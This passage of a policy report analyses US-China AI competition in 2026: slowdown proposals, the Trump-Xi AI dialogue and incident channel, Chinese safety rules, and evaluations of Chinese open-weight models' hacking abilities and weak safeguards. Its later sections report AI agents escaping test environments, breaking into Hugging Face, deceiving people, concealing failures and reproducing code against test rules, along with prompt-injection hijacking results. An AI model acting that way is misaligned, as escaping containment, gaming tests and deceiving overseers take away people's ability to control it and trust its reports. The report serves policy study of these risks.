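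Qian can't show that American officials would still refuse to slow down with a two-year lead, because nobody has tested it. The slowdowns that Anthropic and OpenAI described in November also suggest that some companies will act before the lead grows. Even so, advocates of tighter controls should say how large a lead would be enough, or the controls will not make a slowdown more likely.

Some safety measures cost so little that the size of the lead hardly matters. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in late 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the main American proposals. They would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass deaths. He estimated that the testing would cost about $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion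 or more he expected the next GPT model to cost. People at AI companies told him the full cost, including staff and delays, would be nearer 1% of training costs. He guessed that the next round of demands, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are, might add another 1%.

An extra 2% would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so the US lead would shrink by only about three to six days. He cites an estimate that selling China the chips Nvidia wanted to export in 2025 would have cut the advantage to about twofold. He finds it odd that some people who oppose safety rules because of China also support those sales.

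Alexander's estimate fits Amodei's embedded evaluators fairly well, since they resemble outside audits, but he was not estimating the effect of a slowdown. At half pace, the United States would lose up to half a month of its lead every month.

Leavy opposes a slowdown in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), arguing that Washington should not give up any of its lead and that Trump's instincts were right. The lead is already short, Gao and Gong have said that China should not slow down without good reason, and the frontier may be the one part of AI where America is clearly ahead. If American companies slow down there, China keeps its strengths in manufacturing and narrows the gap in the best models.

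This argument is strong against a long slowdown by the United States alone, which even ChinaTalk expects to use up part of the lead, but weak against safety tests that take a few days or delays that hold up Chinese copies for as long as they hold up the originals. It also depends on a few months at the frontier being very valuable. That is most plausible if AI is about to improve itself very quickly, which is the prospect that led Amodei to call for a slowdown.

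## The US–China talks of September to December 2026

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay appeared. Trump had already refused to slow American AI down, but the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump afterwards spoke of "joint guardrails". By early December, neither government had confirmed that officials had held a session of the dialogue or that the channel was working.

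### What the two governments wrote down in September

The Biden administration held only one round of official AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the September summit.

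Each government then published its own account. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose passage on AI appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released a list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), in which AI is seventh.

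| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

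The two passages are almost identical in substance. Both commit the governments to talking, and neither mentions limits on models, inspections or a slower pace. The Korea Times wrote that the American date probably referred to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi kept the promise if a conversation between them counts as the "next exchange". The phrase could also mean a working session of officials who understand the technology, and there is no sign of one.

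According to the Chinese list, the two armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI channel but may matter as much for AI, because soldiers would be the first to deal with an automated air-defence system that fired by mistake.

The American and Chinese accounts use different names for the technology. The White House wrote that the two leaders had agreed on "super intelligence". The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout, and a ministry spokesperson said only that China respects the American choice of term (Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026)). According to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*, Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, and Beijing neither confirmed nor denied that he did.

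Trump's order on the new term gave regulators 60 days, until late November, to write a legal definition of it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The analyst, Jiang Yuhao, complained that a new name does nothing about the failure of AI investment to raise productivity outside the technology industry. One would expect this objection in China, where plans for AI are mostly about applications.

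Trump set limits on the cooperation as soon as the summit ended, telling reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and adding, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). At the White House, however, Xi had asked for the two countries to draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, probably with the chip controls in mind (Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*). Foreign Minister Wang Yi later described a narrower aim, saying the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue to prevent misuse of AI (The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026)). This aim is easier to reconcile with Trump's position, because the two countries can warn each other about criminals without revealing how they build their models.

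### What the leaders added in Shenzhen

Bessent described the dialogue's aims most fully in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement "firmly in command", and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings, but told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about how far the two countries differ.

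Testing methods are a sensible place to start because they are less sensitive than the models themselves. They are still somewhat sensitive, since a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid would also help a developer who wanted to build one that could.

On 19 November, three days after Washington restricted the renting of advanced chips abroad, Xi told Trump that they should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, Global Times reports. He had said almost the same thing at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to ChinaTalk, so this was existing Chinese policy, not a concession to Trump. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole (The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026)), though it is unclear whether the plan will cover AI.

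The next day Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. The remark departed from Trump's position in September, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*). But he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen summit, where he called superintelligence "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that people had to watch, according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster.

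### An oral understanding and a written one

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This was the meeting's most ambitious result, but as VOA points out, no written statement released after the talks included it.

Both governments have put one precedent in writing. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, counts that understanding and the Geneva talks as a foundation for a binding agreement. The 2024 statement included no inspections or penalties, and it required little of either leader, since neither is likely to want to give a machine that decision. But because it appears in both governments' published accounts, officials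 on either side can quote it to the other, including under a later president.

The understanding that Bessent described covers much more and is therefore vaguer. It is fairly clear whether a person decided to launch a nuclear weapon, but "military decisions" could include choosing targets, shooting down a missile, breaking into a network or sending fuel to the front. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every shot, that an officer can stop a system that chooses its own targets, or only that somebody wrote the system's rules months earlier. A ship under missile attack may have seconds to respond, too little time for an officer to approve each interception. For years Pentagon policy required only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

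Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI because it would let them decide faster than an opponent. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. An officer with ten seconds to accept a recommendation takes part in the decision but has little control over it. Liao also thinks that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and negotiators would need these to choose which decisions to reserve for humans.

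### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") published an essay on the difficulties of governing AI globally. The essay goes well beyond the usual official warnings about misuse, claiming that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. According to jacquesthibs's summary, it also warns that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival.

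In English, "intelligence explosion" normally means runaway recursive self-improvement. Some Chinese readers take the essay's phrase, 智能爆发, more loosely to mean a burst of intelligence, so the writer may not have had that process in mind. The essay's reference to human survival is harder to interpret so mildly.

*Qiushi* belongs to the Party's Central Committee, prints Xi's speeches, and is required reading for many officials, so its essays carry weight. A speech by Xi published there is policy, while an essay by someone else shows what the Party's editors consider fit for officials to read. Unlike the documents behind AI Plus, such an essay gives ministries no instructions or deadlines. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. Other readers may take it as the journal's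 own opinion rather than a change of policy, and the essay does not call for slowing down.

Both readings can be right. The essay is good evidence that the fear of losing control has become respectable inside the Party, but it gives little reason to expect Beijing to act on that fear. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, such fear can lead a trailing country to join a pause. It could also have the opposite effect, since an official who had just learned that AI might soon improve itself could conclude, as Aschenbrenner did, that his own country had to get there first. Chinese companies may be less worried than the essay's author; jacquesthibs's impression is that they have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

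### What an incident channel would need

If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and began shutting down a Chinese port's computers, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether this was an attack. A message from Washington that nobody had ordered the shutdown, with advice on how to stop the agents, might prevent retaliation. Some people have compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone" for this reason, but Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

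After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It covers accidents that may release significant radiation across a border, obliges the country responsible to notify the others at once, and requires each member to name a contact who is always available. An AI channel similarly needs a definition of the incidents it covers, a duty to report them at once, and a contact on each side who is always available.

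The two governments will find it hard to agree on a definition of a serious AI incident because they fear different things. American warnings have mostly been about AI that escapes human control or causes mass deaths. In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described AI as a threat to the Party's hold on power, partly because enemies could spread fake videos (Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a *New York Times* report in Spanish). Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of a fake announcement by Xi that spreads before anyone can correct it. Beijing might well call that a serious AI incident, while Washington might consider it a free speech issue or ordinary fraud.

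The attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei would be a good test for any draft definition. It did little damage, so a definition based on harm would exclude it. One based on what the AI tried to do would include it, along with many minor cases that neither government would want to report.

The duty to report has to reach companies as well as governments, because a company will usually be the first to notice when its model misbehaves. In the United States, the safety accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary, and TechRadar noted that month that the country had no federal AI regulation. China has no comprehensive AI law yet either. Gong Ke, who called for mandatory reporting at the Hong Kong forum, also said there that the two governments should align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which accidents must be reported, according to The Free Press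 Journal.

Even with a duty to warn each other, both governments would have reasons to keep quiet. An alert that a model had broken out of its test environment would reveal to the rival how capable the model is and how weak its safeguards are, and Trump has said he doesn't want to open American work to China. Swedish instruments detected the fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted to the accident, but a failure inside a data centre may leave no trace abroad, so the other side might never learn that it should have been warned.

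Naming a contact does not guarantee that the contact will answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and Beijing refused. A duty officer with technical knowledge would be a better choice than a minister, whose willingness to talk depends on the current state of relations. So far the officials most closely associated with the talks are Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who both mainly handle economic affairs.

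In early December, The Free Press Journal, citing the *South China Morning Post*, said the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

### Whether the race framing is loosening

Some observers find the modest, bureaucratic results encouraging. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability outlast the friendship between the two leaders. Trump's change of tone is also somewhat encouraging, since a president who believed that only the winner mattered would have little reason to want joint guardrails.

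Before the September summit, Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told the *New York Times* that Beijing sees AI safety "through a lens of rivalry" and not as a shared humanitarian mission. He thought it would never trade political security or control of its data for an international safety agreement. His evidence was Chen's article, which treats American models such as Claude Mythos as threats and calls for tighter Party control of AI, partly so that China can compete militarily. But a government that sees its rival's models as a threat can still want to hear about accidents, so Gao's argument is stronger against a broad treaty than against an incident channel.

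The talks can also intensify the rivalry. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed in July that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. A government that sees an offer to talk as weakness may respond by pressing harder, as in the deterrence model.

The two governments can also use the same words and mean different things. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares their accounts of the May summit. Both used the phrase "strategic stability", but Washington presented the summit as a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the whole relationship. The same could happen with "joint guardrails" if Americans take the phrase to mean safety tests and Chinese officials take it to include an end to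 chip restrictions.

Much of the disagreement comes from what people expect talks to change. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, to prevent an accidental war. It did not require either side to stop competing, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing for more than 20 years. In 2026 both governments have moved a little towards treating some AI dangers as shared. But Trump still describes AI as a contest that America is winning and must keep winning, and neither government has given up anything for the other's sake.

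Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could easily name the officials who would send and receive an alert, and doing so would be better evidence of cooperation than another remark to reporters.

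## How a focus on applications changes the risk

By early December 2026, neither government had promised to slow down or to let the other inspect its work, so the danger still depended mostly on what each country did alone. If China mainly wants useful AI, some of the risks of a race fall and others rise. For instance, American companies have less reason to hurry, but anyone can get a free copy of a very capable model.

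### Room for caution

In the 2013 race model, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by its rival's enmity, and a government that is content to come second has low enmity. If China cares more about using AI in factories than about building AGI, American developers should therefore have plenty of time for safety work.

They will use that time only if they believe they have it, and Qian doubts they believe it. She responds to the common worry about China's engineers by pointing out that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. Chinese officials don't make it easier to stay calm. Mint (2026) reports that in September one of them called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States.

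Another difficulty is that the leading American developers are closer to each other than to any Chinese company. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved 65.6%, and GLM-5.2, the best Chinese model in that assessment, solved 39.3%. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 at building attacks on browser software.

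Suppose that, in the race model, a leader is 0.3 ahead of a Chinese company with an enmity of 1, and 0.1 ahead of an American company with an enmity of 0.5. The Chinese company would try to overtake if the leader's safety level rose above 0.3, but the American company would try as soon as it rose above 0.2. The leader therefore sets its safety level at 0.2, and would do so even without the Chinese company.

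The US government could slow all the American AI companies at once, and competition with China is the usual argument against doing so. Chinese restraint would therefore help mainly by weakening that argument in Washington. It would do much less to get the companies to slow down on their own.

### Following a few months behind

A country that copies frontier models can acquire dangerous abilities, whatever it wants the models for. Hacking is the best-documented example. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had expected a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview by February 2027, but Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026.

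*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that the model could build complete attacks on software by itself. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times (*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants tighter restrictions on China, so it has an interest in stressing the threat. But the American testing centre CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, about four months behind the leading American systems.

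GLM-5.3 had caught up with where the American frontier was in April, but the frontier had since advanced. Irregular, an AI security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multistage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

Long operations seem harder to copy than single skills. On 70 short tasks in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

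Followers may not automatically become dangerous. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked near the top on general ability in July but did poorly at hacking. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agentic tasks. If so, an American company could slow the spread of a dangerous skill by preventing others from training on its models' answers about that skill. But GLM-5.3 appeared only a month later, so such a barrier may not last long.

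A delay of a few months is still useful. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, though they also had to get those flaws fixed before a similar model reached everyone else. A follower may also avoid some accidents by learning from the leader's, but only if American companies describe their accidents openly.

### Releasing the weights

Chinese companies give many of their models away partly because people adopt free models quickly. Fast adoption suits a country that wants AI in every factory, but giving a model away also removes most of the developer's control over it. UK AISI notes that the main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which users can often reverse. Two committees of Congress estimated in a joint investigation published in November that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough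 to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

CAISI has tested a series of Chinese open-weight models since 2025. For each model, the table gives one measure of hacking ability, the best American score in the same evaluation, and what CAISI reported about safeguards.

| Model | Evaluation published | Hacking result | Best American result | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
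| DeepSeek R1-0528 | September 2025 | 35.5% of Cybench problems | 73.5% | Complied with 94% of openly malicious requests after a common trick (American models: 8%) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 40% of Cybench problems | 73.5% | No result for harmful requests |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 32% of CTF-Archive-Diamond puzzles | 71% | No result for harmful requests |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 39% of CTF-Archive-Diamond puzzles | 70.5% | Refused most openly malicious requests, but never refused to build attacks in ten practical tasks |
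| Kimi K3 (with the British institute) | July 2026 | Reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average | Step 28.5 | Did not stop it from attempting attacks |

In the safeguards test, GLM-5.2 refused requests that stated a criminal purpose but helped when the same kind of work looked like an ordinary technical job, so an attacker can easily avoid a refusal. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. NIST, the agency that CAISI belongs to, concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small and weakly defended business systems if someone directs it and gets it into the network.

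Readers have good reason to be cautious about CAISI's comparisons. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the first results to announce that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The Decoder thinks CAISI probably has its own political agenda. It notes that in May 2026 CAISI showed the gap between the two countries widening, while the independent Artificial Analysis index showed it holding fairly steady.

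The safeguard tests also compare different kinds of product. CAISI tested the American models with the filters their developers add for customers. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, without any filters the Chinese companies might add to their own services. A customer of Z.ai might therefore get more refusals than CAISI did. But a criminal would download the model too, so the comparison fairly measures what open release makes available. CAISI's results also don't all favor American models. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than a similar American model on five of seven benchmarks. The British institute, which has less reason to favor American companies, also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its own tests.

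There is less evidence of harm outside the laboratory. In late September and early October 2026, someone hacked several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a DeepSeek model with a Chinese open-source tool designed for testing computer defences. It's hard to know whether the attacker would have failed without that model.

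Defenders use open models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face analysed the attack with the open model GLM-5.2 because the more restricted American models had proved less useful, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). American companies also release open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss had more than 20 times as many downloads from Hugging Face in its first month as the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking did.

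Beijing may also change its mind about openness. In July, Xi urged an audience in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) suggests that limits may now be necessary. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported the same month that policy analysts thought tighter rules might be close. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If the Chinese government decided to sprint for AGI, it would have another reason to keep the best weights secret. Secrecy would reduce misuse by outsiders but make several other dangers worse.

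### Putting AI to use everywhere

The more often people use AI, the more often it goes wrong. If one action in a million causes serious damage, agents that take ten million actions a day will cause ten such accidents daily, and agents that take ten billion will cause 10,000. China is quickly moving toward wider use of AI. Brookings describes a phone from ByteDance and ZTE whose assistant operates apps as a person would, and three Chinese companies that are expanding their driverless taxi services in cities around the world.

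Attackers can also hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an email or document that it reads. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords in a simulated environment. By July 2026, none of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried could hijack GLM-5.2, but it was still easier to hijack than American models when CAISI designed attacks specifically for it.

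That improvement suggests how a focus on applications might affect safety. A bank or manufacturer will not buy an agent that strangers can take over, so the developer profits from fixing that flaw. It gains much less from making the model refuse to help hackers, who may not be customers. Commercial pressure therefore favours reliability more than protection against misuse.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models speed up the use of AI in Chinese factories, logistics and robotics, and that this use generates real-world experience. Companies that see thousands of small failures should get better at noticing and stopping them. But a warehouse robot that drops boxes reveals little about whether a far more capable system would deceive the people testing it. Qian told Mint that staff at American laboratories may see more dangerous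 behaviour because they work with more advanced models. China also has no general duty to report AI accidents, though Gong Ke wants to introduce one, so one company's experience may not reach the others.

Wide use can also create dependence. The House investigators looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of the coding tool Cursor. They compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Huawei's equipment needs its maker's support, while a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if Beijing forbids new exports. The company would lose future versions, though, and some newer licences already require large commercial users to negotiate terms. The investigators add that a copied and renamed model is harder to find than a radio on a mast. That is a better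 reason to worry about hidden faults than about Beijing cutting off supply.

Surveillance doesn't require AGI or a frontier model. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes the use of DeepSeek by police as well as soldiers. Researchers at the North University of China used Claude 3 Haiku, a small American model from 2024, to write training data for a system that monitors social media, according to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. Even without AGI, AI can make it easier for one group in China to dominate the rest of the population.

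### Military use

A policy of applying AI widely does not keep it out of weapons, because armed forces use AI too. The best public evidence on China comes from requests for proposals, in which military units describe what they want to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of them from 2023 and 2024. Later requests show that the armed forces quickly became interested in commercial language models. Reuters found a dozen from 2025 that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

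McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, give examples:

- In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province wanted a training ground for cyber operations that would connect to DeepSeek and include "intelligent attack".
- In May 2025, a military laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which it could not legally import, to model radar and infrared signatures with the help of DeepSeek and Qwen.
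- In August 2025, a unit sought a DeepSeek system for translation, writing documents, analysing flight paths and comparing images.
- Other requests involved command of groups of unmanned vehicles, and propaganda and "psychological attack".

The Chinese military's intended uses for AI range from office work to combat. Sixteen chips would be enough to run a large model, but DeepSeek used more than 100 times as many to train V3. The armed forces mostly want to use models that companies have already trained, so McFaul and Bresnick argue that American limits on those companies' chips would also slow the military. By the same reasoning, limits imposed after a model is public come too late to keep the military from using it, because soldiers can download it too.

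A request shows that a unit wanted a system, but not that it received a working one or used it in the field. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot measure the scale of use. The House committees, whose findings appear in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), did not identify any live operation that used DeepSeek. They reported that people linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed. Cheung and Lau found that some powerful Chinese institutions back DeepSeek's use in the armed forces while others remain sceptical.

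Private suppliers are an important part of the system. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 764 AI-related contracts won by companies and other suppliers that declared no state ownership, more than in either of its other two categories, though it describes state-owned firms as the leaders overall.

The United States also buys AI from private companies for its armed forces, and began earlier, with Project Maven. According to CSET researchers, whose work The Decoder describes in *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, it has more compute and more experience of military operations. But it buys slowly, and the Pentagon's relations with suppliers have been difficult. In early 2026 Washington classified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which in effect cut a leading developer off from government work. Defense Secretary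 Pete Hegseth has ordered a "wartime approach" to internal obstacles.

The military rivalry is real on both sides, and it could cause an accident even without AGI. But a Chinese focus on applications makes a preventive war less likely, because neither side has a strong reason to attack first if it doesn't expect the other to gain a decisive advantage soon.

### A sudden change of course

China's preference for applications could end abruptly if its leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. A small shift of this kind has already happened. According to Mint, the Chinese government was alarmed when Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do, and it pushed Chinese companies to match it. Until then the government had mostly asked companies for useful products, but now it wanted a specific frontier ability, for what it probably saw as defensive reasons.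 Z.ai said it had such an ability by August.

This creates a difficulty for Americans who want a larger lead so that they have time to be careful, because a larger lead may frighten Beijing more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI capabilities are harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments can reach very different estimates of the balance between them. Chinese officials would have to guess what American companies had not released, and they might overestimate it.

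If Beijing focuses on applications, the engineers, power supplies and large computing clusters that serve factories could also support a later AGI programme, much as a civilian nuclear industry shortens the path to a bomb.

China's shortage of chips is the best reason to doubt that such a programme would get far. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute. Even if Beijing put half of all Chinese compute into one project, an American company with a quarter of the American total would have about eight times as much. The project would also take compute from the businesses that AI Plus is supposed to help. Beijing might then rely more on theft, or on threats to sabotage American data centres, so a crash programme could be dangerous even if it had little chance of winning.

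The response to Mythos was also much smaller than a crash programme for AGI. Companies that already wanted to improve their models received encouragement to do so. There is no public evidence that Beijing took compute away from other users.

### What China's safety rules cover

If Chinese companies stay close to the frontier, the world's safety depends partly on Chinese rules. The AI Safety Governance Framework is the broadest statement of official thinking. A technical standards committee under the cyberspace regulator writes the framework, and the regulator uses the yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

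The first version, in September 2024, already said that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and included "preventing loss of control" among its principles. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also describes growing concern about the abuse of open models, alongside the Party's constant attention to what AI writes. The update of 14 September 2026 said that AI was becoming better at acting on people's behalf, affecting the physical world and deceiving.

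The framework guides people who write standards. It doesn't set a level of capability at which a company must stop training, so its language about human survival affects laboratories less than the wording suggests. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued more specific guidelines on agents. The agencies call on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and want users to keep the final decision. The guidelines mention "operational loss of control", which could be as ordinary as an agent that keeps placing orders after its owner tells it to stop.

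China still has no general AI law. A foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting in August that research on broader legislation was speeding up. For now the government prefers what The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach, with separate rules for agents, companion chatbots, synthetic media and the labelling of AI-generated content. This lets regulators respond quickly to a new product, but there may be no rule that covers a danger common to many products.

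Companies must also pass a security assessment and register their models before offering generative AI to the Chinese public. A company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without doing either, and loss of control could begin during internal use.

### Controlling what a model says and what it can do

Much of the effort behind Chinese approvals goes into political content, with a measurable effect on models' answers. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English. Such rules affect what people can read, but a model that complies with them may still be able to write a cyberattack. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released under the same approval system, never refused to build one in CAISI's ten practical tasks.

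The two kinds of control partly overlap. A regulator that can delay a chatbot over politics could also delay it over hacking or biological risks, and developers who know how to make a model avoid one subject can try the same methods on another. But testing for forbidden opinions is fairly simple, because an official can read the answers. A tester needs specialists, secure computers and weeks of work to find out whether a model can attack a power grid or is hiding its abilities.

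Public evidence that Chinese companies do this work is scarce. Anthropic, a rival, found that few Chinese developers had published safety results in 2025. CAISI's assessment supports that finding for one developer, Z.ai, which published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, agent security or safeguards. Companies may run tests without publishing the results, and Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments. But unless the results are published, the public can't judge whether the tests were hard enough to reveal a loss of control.

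Z.ai did become more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3. Because the model was so good at hacking, the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues later found that simple techniques still got past those safeguards in most of their simulated tests. Two weeks was probably too short, and more time could not have made the safeguards permanent because the weights are open.

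Outsiders have found most of the known warning signs. In August, Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, so it reached correct answers by breaking the test's rules. Reuters counted at least 20 studies in which agents based on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around limits. It found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control on its own, as American agents had. The difference may reflect better control, weaker models or less reporting, and the published studies aren't enough to tell which.

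Tang Jie has promised that Z.ai will spend billions of dollars on "extreme safety governance", including research into how AI makes decisions, while it works on self-improving models. CAISI puts the company's 2025 revenue at $105 million. Even after raising $5 billion in September, Z.ai would have to spend a very large share of its money on safety to keep that promise soon.

American and Chinese safety practices differ mainly because the leading American companies publish much more about dangerous abilities and let government testers examine models before release. When a Chinese company releases a model with similar abilities a few months later, there is therefore less public evidence that anyone has checked those abilities. American rules are not clearly stricter, since the accord that companies signed at the White House is voluntary and China has detailed requirements for services that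 the United States leaves largely unregulated.

### Three cases

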